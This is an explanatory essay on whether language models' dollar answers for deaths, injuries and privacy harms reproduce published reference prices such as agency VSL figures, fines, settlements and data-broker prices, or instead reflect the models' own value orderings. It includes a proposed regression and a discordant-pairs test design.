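# Do Language Models' Dollar Valuations Repeat Prices From Their Training Text?

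## What a dollar answer from a language model could mean

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing that contains many prices, including fines, court awards, wage tables, and official valuations of safety rules. People ask these models to value things that have no market price. For example, a researcher might ask what preventing one death is worth in US dollars and get the answer "about 8 million dollars". Economists call this quantity the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the total amount a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Government agencies publish figures for it.

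The model could have arrived at the 8 million (an invented figure, like the others in this example) in several ways. One is recall, in which the model learned the figure, or a close variant of it, during training and repeated it in answer to the question. A reference price is a figure that was published before the model was trained and that the model could repeat in this way.

The model may instead have calculated its answer. Suppose it has stored the facts that workers in a dangerous trade earn 800 dollars a year more than similar workers elsewhere, and that their extra risk of dying on the job is 1 in 10,000 a year. Ten thousand such workers together receive an extra 8 million dollars for one expected death, and a model can do that multiplication even if the result was not in its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?*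 that a model can add two numbers correctly even if that sum never appeared in its training text, so an output by itself does not prove memorisation. The wage and risk figures in the example would still come from documents.

The number may also come from the prompt, the text that the user supplies. If the question mentions a guard rail that costs 5 million dollars, the answer may be close to 5 million. A number that pulls the answer towards itself is called an anchor. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which covers 31 models, finds that when the prompt conflicts with a memorised answer, models tend to give the memorised answer more often if they are larger or if the subject is mentioned more frequently, though model families differ widely.

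The figure may instead reflect a value ordering, which is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst that the model's choices follow, whether or not money is involved. A model has such an ordering, at least for these three outcomes, if it regularly chooses preventing a death over preventing a broken leg, and preventing a broken leg over saving someone an hour in a queue.

An ordering alone cannot produce a figure of 8 million dollars, though, because it doesn't specify how much higher one outcome ranks than another. Prices of 8 million, 20,000 and 15 dollars for the death, the leg and the hour fit the ranking, and so do prices of 300, 200 and 100. The magnitude has to come from something else, most obviously stored prices or numbers in the prompt. A single answer can therefore combine a ranking from the model's own pattern of choices with a scale from something in its training text.

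Researchers still ask for dollars because dollars put unlike things on one scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2010) explains in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* that monetary terms let analysts compare different types of benefit in the same units and subtract the costs. Dollar answers from language models likewise let researchers compare a death, an hour of waiting and a leaked medical record with one another, and compare one model's prices with another's or with those of human respondents.

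If the model recalled its figure of 8 million dollars, however, the figure reflects what was in its training text. Two models could differ by 3 million dollars because one was trained on more text from 2012 and the other on more from 2022. People usually ask about a model's priorities to predict what it will do when it has to choose between preventing a death and achieving something else, and neither figure would help with that. Some models decline to price a life, but these refusals aren't evidence about recall because they contain no figure to trace.

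### Stated prices and inferred prices

"Worth" has two standard meanings in economics. Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give up to obtain a good or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept is the least that someone would take to give up a good or bear a harm. Which one applies depends on who holds the right initially. For example, residents of a quiet street might pay to keep a night bar out, but if the law entitles them to quiet, the bar's owner might have to compensate them. The question about preventing one death does not make clear which one is meant, and neither do some of the documents a model was trained on. EPA (2024) uses "willingness to pay" for both concepts in the third edition of its guidelines. A language model has no money to give up, so researchers use a model's "willingness to pay" to mean a trade-off implied by its answers or choices.

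The simplest way to get a price from a language model is a direct price question, which asks the model to state an amount of money. The human counterpart is contingent valuation, which the OECD describes as a survey method where respondents state directly what they would pay, or accept in compensation, for a hypothetical change in something that has no market. Economists still argue about whether the method is valid with people. Using it with a language model adds a further difficulty, because the question is worded almost like a request to look something up.

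An inferred price avoids asking for a figure. Researchers give the model many pairs of options whose prices vary, record which option it picks, and calculate the amount from the picks. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, do this with 240 pairs of hotel rooms. The usual tool is the logit model. It gives each option a score V, a weighted sum of the option's features, and treats whatever the features leave out as random. The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

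P(A) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score pulls ahead. Fitting the model means finding the weights, called coefficients, that make the recorded choices most probable.

Price is one of the features, and its coefficient, α, should be negative because a higher price makes an option less attractive. If a desirable feature has coefficient β, one more unit of it raises the score by β, and each extra dollar of price lowers the score by −α. The price increase that exactly cancels the gain is therefore β / (−α), the formula given in lecture slides from George Washington University.

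In an invented example, a model books trains for a traveller. A fit to its choices gives weights of 0.6 for each hour saved, 0.9 for a refundable ticket and −0.03 for each dollar of price. An hour saved is then worth 0.6 / 0.03 = 20 dollars, and refundability is worth 30 dollars. If one train is an hour faster and 20 dollars more expensive than another, the two are valued equally, and the model should pick the faster one half the time. The predicted share is 57% if the faster train is 10 dollars more expensive, and 35% if it is 40 dollars more expensive.

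If all three coefficients were ten times as large, the hour would still be worth 20 dollars, but the 57% would become 95%, so the dollar value alone doesn't show how consistent the choices are. Outcomes can also be compared without dollars. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 shows that the choices treat a refundable ticket as equal to saving an hour and a half. This is an exchange rate, the amount of one outcome that a model's choices treat as equal to one unit of another.

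Dividing by the price coefficient makes the inferred price very sensitive to small changes in that coefficient when it is close to zero. With a coefficient of −0.003 instead of −0.03, the same hour would be valued at 200 dollars instead of 20. Carson (2019) shows that the standard error of such a price, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is undefined when correctly calculated, because the estimate of the price coefficient always leaves some possibility that the true value is arbitrarily close to zero. A very high inferred price can mean that the model's choices depend strongly on the feature, or only that they hardly depend on price.

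Inferred prices can also reflect recall. A model that had memorized "20 dollars an hour" from a transport manual could compare each price difference with that figure, and the fitted value would then be 20 dollars an hour. The method does avoid asking the model directly for a dollar figure, which would make it more likely to recite one.

### How a model stores text

A language model stores whatever it retains of a price in its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that govern its predictions. It has no library of documents to consult. It can reproduce strings word for word when they recur often in its training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that verbatim reproduction increases with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training text and the length of the prompt. A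 review by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, reports that models seldom memorise passages with few duplicates. It also distinguishes exact memorisation from approximate memorisation, where the output resembles the source but doesn't match it exactly.

Inexact copies of a passage can also help a model memorize it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten versions of a passage in training text and measured how detectable the passage was from the trained model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing four tokens (words or pieces of words) in the copies lowered the score only from 0.90 to 0.87. Changing roughly a third of the tokens lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a passage planted once. This matters for prices because news stories, lecture notes and regulatory filings can all give the same official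 figure in different wording.

Language models can memorise even rare strings, and larger models are more prone to it. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the text that a family of open models reproduced exactly. Most of it was recitation of strings with at least six duplicates in the training data. Some was reconstruction of predictable patterns, such as counting sequences, which a model can complete even if it never saw them. The remainder, rarer strings with no such pattern, made up 4.5% of the memorised text in the smallest model and 11.3% in the largest.

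When language models recall less common facts, they typically get some details wrong. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references and checked more than 8,900 of them. Recall improved with model size and with the amount of published work on the topic. In the middle of the range, models named real papers but gave the wrong year, venue or co-author. One very small model gave nine references in political science, eight of which were the same book with different publication years. The experiment did not cover quantities such as prices, but a model could plausibly attach a wrong amount to the right agency in the same way, so an answer close to a published price but not equal to it could still come from recall.

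A model can also store a fact without being able to recall it directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 25–33% of them. When models built to reason before answering were allowed to do so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but not directly recalled. A model that fails to state a published price when asked may therefore still have stored it, and may state it if asked a different question or allowed to reason more.

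### Horton on memorisation and performativity

In economics, the worry about recall goes back at least to Horton's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). Horton, an economist at MIT, proposed using language models in place of human subjects and ran versions of well-known experiments on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. An obvious objection is that GPT-3's training text described the experiments and the model was repeating the results. Horton admits to starting with this view but rejects it, partly because models regularly make up facts, which pure repetition would not produce. That argument is weak because invention in one answer is no evidence against recall in another. Smith and colleagues' data show that the same model can recall one reference correctly and invent the next.

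Horton takes more seriously a narrower worry, which he calls performativity. A model may behave as economic theory predicts because its training text included the theory. Horton replies by comparing GPT-3 to a student who has crammed from textbooks. It could give the number π when a question was worded like a textbook's, but could not apply π in simple practical settings. He still advises researchers to avoid textbook framing, and warns that performativity becomes a greater concern as models become more capable.

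Horton also tested directly whether GPT-3 could recall the results of one of the experiments, which came from a 2002 paper by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In it, people chose between two ways of dividing money. Horton asked GPT-3 what fraction of the original subjects had picked the option called "Left" in four of the scenarios. It answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, but the true figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%. GPT-3 plainly could not recite these numbers on request, but Calderon and colleagues' results are a reason not to conclude more than that. The test also offers little reassurance about prices, because four percentages from a laboratory study are obscure, whereas an official value for preventing a death is the sort of figure that many documents repeat.

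In a later version of the paper, Horton and co-authors distinguish shallow memorisation from a more useful kind. A game theory student who memorises only that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma is lost when the payoffs change, while one who memorises the definition of an equilibrium can apply it to a new game. They argue that memorisation does harm only when it is so shallow that it fails in new situations, and that performativity may even be desirable if the theory is correct.

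That position is reasonable for simulating people, since a model that has learned true findings about human behaviour should predict it better. But it does not help someone who wants to know the model's own priorities. Here, the good student corresponds to a model that has learned how economists derive the value of a statistical life from wages and risks, and can apply the method to a hazard that no agency has priced. Its answer might be accurate, but it would still be the economists' valuation. Horton's advice about framing is also hard to follow here, because "what is it worth to prevent one death?" is already close to a textbook question.

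## Published prices that a model could repeat

Prices for deaths, injuries, broken rules and personal records enter a model's training text mostly from government agencies that put a dollar value on safety rules, laws that set fines, legal settlements, and the trade in personal data. These amounts serve different purposes, and many exist in several published versions.

### Agency values for preventing a death

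Government agencies use the VSL to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A web page of questions and answers, EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, gives a worked example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. The reduction prevents one expected death in the group, and for that the group would pay

100,000 × $100 = $10 million

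Dividing one person's $100 payment by the 1/100,000 reduction in risk also gives $10 million. Nobody in the example pays that much, and EPA stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

The $10 million here is an illustration, not EPA's own value, but a model could still repeat it. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains the same calculation with a payment of $10, which gives $1 million.

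EPA's recommended value is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of their analysis. An appendix to the agency's guidelines, EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), gives it as $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. EPA (2016) gave $9.7 million in 2013 dollars, derived from $4.8 million in 1990 dollars. All of these amounts come from the same set of studies, but inflation alone does not account for the differences between them, because the $9.7 million also includes growth in incomes and the $10.7 million does not.

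EPA's value of a statistical life is the mean of a statistical distribution fitted to 26 estimates, which range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. According to *Revisiting the Environmental Protection Agency's Value of a Statistical Life* (2023), the estimates come from 17 studies of wages in risky jobs and five surveys, all from between 1974 and 1991. EPA concedes that studies this old may reflect outdated preferences.

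For several years starting in 2004, EPA's air office used a different figure, $5.5 million. The agency's web page gives it in 1999 dollars, while the appendix gives it in 2000 dollars. A model's answer would therefore match an official document if it gave either year with this figure.

The US Department of Transportation applies its own VSL to road safety and other transport projects. The current amount is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page that the department keeps up to date. The page also lists a value for every year back to 2012, when it was $9.1 million. Older memoranda give much lower amounts. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Department of Transportation, 2008) reports that the department started at $2.5 million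 in 1993, and a later memorandum with the same title (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2011) gives $5.8 million for the 2008 revision.

Inflation explains only part of the gap between the two agencies' figures. For 2022, the Department of Transportation used $12.5 million and EPA used $10.7 million. For 2013, EPA's figure was higher, at $9.7 million compared with $9.2 million at the Department of Transportation.

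The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes low, central and high values for preventing a death. For 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) lists them as $6.6 million, $14.1 million and $21.5 million. HHS also derives a price for a year of life from the central value. A 40-year-old can expect about 40.7 more years, but HHS discounts future years, so later years count for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40.7 years count as 23.1, and dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per year of life. At 7%, they count as only 13.7, which gives $1,030,000. HHS publishes both numbers, along with a default value of $20.27 for an hour of unpaid time.

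In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, issued guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult value, for use in sensitivity analysis (a check of how much a result depends on its assumptions). The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting in its Federal Register notice (2026) that the evidence consisted of a handful of surveys and that the method would halve a person's value on their 18th birthday. A model trained on text from 2024 or 2025 might repeat the $26 million figure without mentioning the withdrawal.

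Amounts outside the United States are often much lower, partly because they don't measure the same thing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, values a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, divides this into £1,694,000 of human costs and £570,000 of financial costs, such as lost output and legal expenses. Only the human part resembles a VSL. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the whole amount would be about $2.9 million, a fifth of the Department of Transportation's figure. The OECD, however, recommends similar base values for the United States ($8.5 million) and the European Union ($8.4 million). Its US value is more than $5 million below the Department of Transportation's.

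So many estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) have been published that almost any answer between $7 million and $15 million is close to one of them. If a model values preventing one death at $8 million, its answer matches no current US agency figure but is close to the $8.06 million estimate from a study on EPA's list. A match with a distinctive figure such as £2,264,000 is better evidence of repetition than a match with a round $10 million.

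### How US agencies moved from lost earnings to willingness to pay

Until about 1980, US agencies valued a death mainly by the money lost. The Vanderbilt University economist W. Kip Viscusi, whose work produced the modern figures, described the old practice to the journalist Merrefield in *W. Kip Viscusi on how the US government assigns monetary value*. Agencies looked at what courts awarded after fatal accidents at work, which was essentially the victim's future earnings, perhaps with medical costs and something for pain and suffering. The total came to a few hundred thousand dollars, which agencies called the "cost of death" because "value of life" sounded sacrilegious.

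The change followed a dispute over a rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed for hazardous chemicals in workplaces. OSHA had used the cost of death in its analysis and found that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. OSHA still wanted the rule, but the White House budget office rejected it. When officials asked Viscusi to examine the disagreement, he replaced the cost of death with his own estimate of $3 million to $4 million, based on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. The benefits rose about tenfold and exceeded the costs. By Viscusi's account, the White House approved the rule the day after his analysis arrived.

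Lost earnings measure what the economy loses when someone dies, so by this method a retired person's death costs almost nothing. Willingness to pay measures how much people give up for a little more safety, so it also covers retired people, who spend money on safety products such as smoke detectors. Agencies also count the extra pay for risky work as willingness to pay.

Viscusi attributes the switch partly to agencies' self-interest, because higher values made their rules easier to justify. He recalls that the Department of Transportation was slower than other agencies to raise its figure because it had started from the low court awards, and that car industry representatives told the department a million dollars was enough. He now considers $13 million reasonable.

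Text from before and after the switch is still in circulation, so a model could have learned values for the same death that differ by a factor of ten or more. An answer of $300,000 could repeat a figure from the 1970s, and someone who compared it only with current VSLs would miss that.

### What EPA changed in January 2026

In January 2026 EPA issued a final rule on pollution from new combustion turbines, the gas-burning engines in many power plants. In the economic analysis for the rule, EPA (2026) said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, no more than 2.5 micrometres across) until it was confident enough in its modelling. It would still estimate how much pollution a rule prevents.

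To calculate those dollar values, EPA analysts estimated how many tons of pollution a rule would prevent, how much cleaner the air would become where people live, and how many deaths and illnesses that would avoid. They then multiplied the number of avoided deaths by the VSL. A hypothetical rule that prevented 50 deaths a year, at $10.7 million each, would have mortality benefits of $535 million a year. Under the new practice, EPA gives the tons of pollution prevented and describes the health effects in words. The turbine analysis still links fine particles to premature death, bronchitis and asthma attacks.

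EPA's stated reason is that its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. It criticises a shortcut that applies one national average benefit to each ton of pollution, although a ton's effect depends on the weather and how many people live nearby. It also argues that health effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner. EPA lists the valuation of deaths among the uncertainties, but most of its argument concerns how many deaths a ton of pollution causes, not the dollar value of preventing each one.

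Economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, reply that EPA had published uncertainty ranges with its estimates for decades and that expert panels had repeatedly reviewed the methods. They also object that EPA still reports costs in dollars, even though costs are uncertain too. The second objection is strong. In the turbine analysis, EPA estimates that the rule will save industry a net $33.8 million to $87.0 million through 2032 at a 3% discount rate, but it gives no comparable figure for health. The analysis for a stricter version proposed in 2024 put the health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

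Much of the public heard the change described as a new price for life. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) quotes a New York Times headline that put EPA's value for human life at "Zero Dollars". In the Fortune article *The EPA just valued a human life at $0*, the shareholder advocate Behar (2026) wrote that zero had replaced a VSL of about $11.7 million "per person".

That misdescribes the change in two ways. EPA stopped multiplying by the VSL in analyses of two pollutants, but it did not set the VSL to zero. Its web page, last updated on 26 January 2026, still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Other agencies kept their values, and HHS published its VSL of $14.1 million two months later. The VSL also measures the value of slightly reducing a risk for many people, not the value of one person's life. Joselow reported in the New York Times that economists say people often confuse the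 two.

An omitted amount is also different from a price of zero. A spokesperson told Jacobo (2026), in *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution*, that not putting a dollar value on health effects does not mean ignoring them, and Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* points out that the law does not allow EPA to ignore health when it sets air rules. But the critics are right that a benefit without a figure adds no more to the dollar total of a cost-benefit analysis than a benefit of zero. Viscusi, who called the change irresponsible, was making this point when he told Merrefield that the government now says "your life is worth nothing".

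In tests of language models, "$0" now counts as another published price. A model trained on news from 2026 could repeat it when asked about EPA, and that answer would reflect a headline rather than indifference to deaths.

### Fines

Legislators usually set a maximum fine for each violation, and regulators or courts choose the amount in each case. OSHA's maximum in 2025 was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. A violation is "serious" if the hazard could probably cause death or severe injury.

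Privacy laws also set maximum fines. Under Article 83 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the most serious infringements carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The California Consumer Privacy Act originally set maximums of $2,500 per violation and $7,500 per intentional violation. The state's privacy regulator raised these to $2,663 and $7,988 in January 2025, so both pairs now appear in published text.

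Fines are mainly meant to deter violations. Suppose a firm saves $5,000 by leaving out a machine guard, and inspectors catch one such firm in ten. A fine must exceed $50,000 to make the violation unprofitable on average. The harm to workers is not part of that calculation. Some economists would instead set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection, which here would be ten times the harm.

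The maximum fine is also a poor guide to what offenders pay. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, while many other GDPR fines are for a few thousand euros. A model asked what a privacy violation "costs" could repeat the legal limit, the fine from a famous case or a typical penalty, and these differ by several orders of magnitude.

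### Settlements

The parties to a lawsuit negotiate a settlement. In a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of many, a judge also has to approve it. The payment per person or item depends on the settlement total, the number of claimants and the lawyers' fees.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 480,000 works and came to roughly $3,000 per work before fees. Copyright law helps explain the amount, because US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The payment was about four times the minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. It reflects what each side stood to lose at trial rather than the books' retail prices, many of which would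 have been under $30.

Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims that it had stored scans of Illinois users' faces without their consent. The state's biometric privacy law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2022, the approximately 1.6 million people who filed claims received around $397 each. If twice as many had claimed, each would have received about half as much for the same scan.

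A published amount can differ from what people are paid, as in the settlement over a data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The breach exposed the records of about 147 million people. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that they could choose $125 in cash instead of free credit monitoring. The FTC soon warned applicants to expect far less, because so many people had applied and the fund for these payments held only $31 million, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. A model could still associate the breach with $125.

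### Prices for personal data

Data brokers collect information about people and sell it cheaply, usually in lists of thousands of names. In 2013 the Financial Times reported that basic details such as age, gender and location cost $0.50 per thousand people, or $0.0005 each. A list of people with particular health conditions cost about $0.26 per name. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Duke University report buying such data for as little as $0.12 per record.

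People ask far more for data about themselves. In *Your Browsing Behavior for a Big Mac* (2013), Carrascal and colleagues ran auctions in which web users in Spain named the least they would take for a piece of their own information. The lowest bidder sold the information and received the amount of the second-lowest bid, so participants had no incentive to exaggerate. They valued items of their browsing history at about €7, and details such as their age and address at about €25.

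The price people put on data privacy depends on whether they are asked what they would pay or what they would accept. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed Americans and found a median willingness to pay of $5 a month to keep their data private. The median willingness to accept, for giving companies access to the same data, was $80 a month, or 16 times as much. A model that answers "$5" or "$80" could be repeating a figure from this study.

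Brokers' prices are low because a broker can sell the same record many times and copying it costs almost nothing. A buyer pays no more than it expects to earn from the record, perhaps through slightly better advertising. The possible harm to the person on the list does not affect the broker or the buyer.

### Comparing the four kinds of price

An agency value, a fine, a settlement and a broker's price for the same event can differ widely because they measure different things. A VSL measures a trade-off between money and small risks. A fine is meant to deter, a settlement compensates people and ends a dispute, and a broker charges what buyers will pay. OSHA can fine an employer at most $16,550 for a hazard that could kill a worker, if the violation is not wilful or repeated, while the Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at more than 800 times that amount.

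For the same reason, the amounts do not rank harms by severity. The GDPR's €20 million is higher than any current US agency's central VSL, but that does not mean mishandling customer records is worse than a death. The amount was about $3,000 for a pirated book and $397 for a face scan, a difference that reflects copyright law and the number of claimants more than which wrong was worse.

Prices from a single source can rank harms sensibly. HSE values a fatal injury at £2,264,000 and a non-fatal injury with at least a week off work at £45,600, a ratio of about 50 to 1. A model that had memorised both figures would rank death above injury by a plausible margin without comparing the two harms. Recall is easier to detect when the prices come from different families of published prices and their order looks strange.

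The table lists figures that a tester could compare with a model's answers. Each figure includes its year and unit, which help date the text a model may have recalled it from.

| Good or harm | Figure | Year | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a death, EPA | $7.4 million | 2006 dollars | Expected death | EPA |
| Preventing a death, EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 dollars | Expected death | EPA |
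| Preventing a death, US transport | $14.2 million | Base year 2025 | Expected death | Department of Transportation |
| Preventing a death, HHS | $14.1 million | 2026, in 2025 dollars | Expected death | Kearsley |
| Year of life, HHS | $611,000 | 2026, in 2025 dollars | Life-year, 3% discount rate | Kearsley |
| Preventing the death of a minor | $26 million | 2024, withdrawn 2026 | Expected death | Federal Register |
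| Fatal injury at work, Britain | £2,264,000 | 2025 prices | Death, including financial costs | HSE |
| Serious workplace safety violation | $16,550 | 2025 | Maximum per violation | OSHA |
| Grave data protection infringement | €20 million or 4% of turnover | In force since 2018 | Maximum fine | GDPR, Article 83 |
| Privacy violation, California | $2,500, later $2,663 | 2020, 2025 | Maximum per unintentional violation | California Consumer Privacy Act |
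| Pirated book | About $3,000 | 2025 | Work, before fees | *Bartz v. Anthropic* |
| Stored face scan | About $397 | 2022 | Claimant | Facebook settlement |
| Exposed credit record | $125 (announced) | 2019 | Claimant | FTC |
| Age, gender and location | $0.0005 | 2013 | Person, broker's price | Financial Times |
| Military personnel record | From $0.12 | 2023 | Record, broker's price | Sherman and colleagues |
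| Own browsing history, Spain | About €7 | 2013 | Item, willingness to accept | Carrascal and colleagues |
| Own data, United States | $5 to protect, $80 to give up | 2019 | Month, medians | Winegar and Sunstein |

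## How recall and a value ordering predict different answers

Suppose a researcher asks a language model to put dollar values on several dozen goods and harms, then looks up a published price for each. If the two lists look alike, the model may have recalled the prices, or it may have a value ordering similar to that of the people whose behaviour the prices reflect. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher needs a third list that shows how the model ranks the same items when the prompt doesn't mention money.

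A single equation relates the three lists:

log P = a + b · log R + c · v + error

For each good, P is the price the model states, R is the reference price, and v is the good's score from non-monetary choices. To estimate v, the researcher repeatedly has the model choose between two outcomes, such as preventing a broken leg or preventing the leak of a medical record, and fits a logit model with no price term to its choices. P could also be a price inferred from the model's choices. *PriceBench* (2026) inferred dollar amounts from the booking choices of 28 models, so this is practical for many models.

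The equation uses logarithms because the prices run from fractions of a cent to millions of dollars. On a logarithmic scale, doubling any price moves it the same distance. The coefficient b is the percentage by which P rises when R rises by 1%, and c sets the factor by which P grows with each extra point of v. The constant a scales every price by the same factor. If a model recalled each published price and added 30% for inflation, b would still be 1 and only a would change.

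If the model only recalls prices, b is near 1 and c is near 0, because its choices don't help predict its stated amounts once the researcher knows the published price. If a value ordering affects the answers, c is positive with R held fixed, meaning that among goods with the same published price, the model states higher amounts for the ones it chooses more often. If both processes contribute, both coefficients are positive.

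The scores have no natural unit, and a model that chooses more consistently gets more widely spaced scores. The sign of c is still meaningful, but a researcher would have to express the scores in standard deviations before comparing the size of c between models.

Nobody appears to have run this regression on the prices language models give for deaths, injuries or personal data. The closest published work is in finance. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tests whether a model's forecasts are more accurate when a separate query suggests that the model remembers the outcome.

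### Why agreement with published prices proves little

Published prices reflect human values. The value of a statistical life is based largely on pay for dangerous jobs, and the British workplace figures are far higher for a death than for an injury. A model could learn from novels, news and advice columns that death is much worse than a broken arm without storing any official figure. R and v therefore tend to rise together, and the model's dollar answers will correlate with both, whichever produced them.

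Correlation between log R and v makes c hard to estimate precisely. If the correlation is r, the standard error of c is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be with no correlation. A correlation of 0.87 doubles the standard error, and one of 0.95 more than triples it. Testing four times as many goods compensates for a doubling.

Testing more goods does not help if the researcher has measured R badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give the example of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link between them. But when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt instead, a false link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each. The ratings captured only part of the variation in temperature, and ice cream sales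 reflected some of the rest.

Larger samples make the false finding more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 48% for 3,000 observations with moderate correlations and poorly measured variables, compared with the usual test's nominal rate of 5%. For 30,000 observations with weaker correlations, the rate is 76%.

In the price regression, R plays the part of temperature. Suppose a model does nothing except recall prices, but the researcher's list does not always contain the version that the model recalled. Set the variances of v and of the true recalled log price to 1, let r be the correlation between them, and let s² be the variance of the errors in the list. In a very large sample, the regression then gives

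b = (1 − r²) / (1 + s² − r²)

c = r · s² / (1 + s² − r²)

With r = 0.8 and s² = 0.25, b is 0.59 and c is 0.33. A researcher would conclude that the model's value ordering affects its prices, even though it has no effect.

Such errors are almost unavoidable with the value of a statistical life, which differs by agency and year. The researcher can reduce them by asking the model separately for each agency's figure and using its answers as R, although a model may have stored a figure that it fails to state. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error together with the coefficients.

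Noise in v causes the opposite mistake. If a model's prices come entirely from its value ordering but the scores capture that ordering poorly, log R will partly account for what the scores miss, and b will be positive. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives a reason to expect such noise. It measured how often models preferred each outcome on a seven-outcome ladder to an outside alternative, where each outcome was meant to be more attractive than the last. With reasoning switched off, nine model variants showed a clear upward trend. But their scores for strict monotonicity, which requires the preference to rise with every step, averaged only 59.5%, and the lowest was 10.1%.

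A positive c could also come from a model confusing different kinds of value. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated sentences for moral, grammatical or economic value, each on a scale from −10 to +10, and some models conflated the three. If a model states a high price for something because the description sounds virtuous, its prices may follow its non-monetary choices even though it hasn't weighed how much the thing is worth.

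### Discordant pairs

A discordant pair is two goods for which the model's non-monetary choices favor the one with the lower published price. Recall and a value ordering predict opposite dollar rankings for such a pair, but the same ranking for most pairs.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has reference prices and scores for preventing six harms. Pure recall predicts that the model will state the reference prices. A value ordering predicts only the ranking, so the example assumes a scale that starts at $10 for a score of 0 and multiplies by ten for each further point. The last column shows a mixture in which the published prices have most of the influence (with logarithms to base 10, a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and c = 0.2).

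| Harm prevented | Reference price (pure recall) | Score v | Pure value ordering | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expected death | $10,000,000 | 6 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Broken leg | $40,000 | 4 | $100,000 | $48,000 |
| Piracy of a novel | $3,000 | 1 | $100 | $1,520 |
| Week of severe back pain | $500 | 2 | $1,000 | $574 |
| Leaked medical record | $100 | 3 | $10,000 | $251 |
| Hour in a queue | $10 | 0 | $10 | $10 |

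The six harms form 15 pairs. Pure recall and a pure value ordering agree on the order of 12 of them. Both put the death above the leg, for example, though recall makes it 250 times as expensive and the value ordering 100 times. That difference in size is not informative, because it depends on the tenfold scale that the example assumed. The other three pairs are discordant:

| Pair | Pure recall | Pure value ordering | Mixture |
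|---|---|---|---|
| Novel and medical record | Novel costs 30 times as much | Record costs 100 times as much | Novel costs 6 times as much |
| Novel and back pain | Novel costs 6 times as much | Back pain costs 10 times as much | Novel costs 2.6 times as much |
| Back pain and medical record | Back pain costs 5 times as much | Record costs 10 times as much | Back pain costs 2.3 times as much |

The prices from the pure value ordering have a correlation of 0.87 with the reference prices when both are in logarithms. A researcher who looked only at this correlation could easily mistake them for recalled prices.

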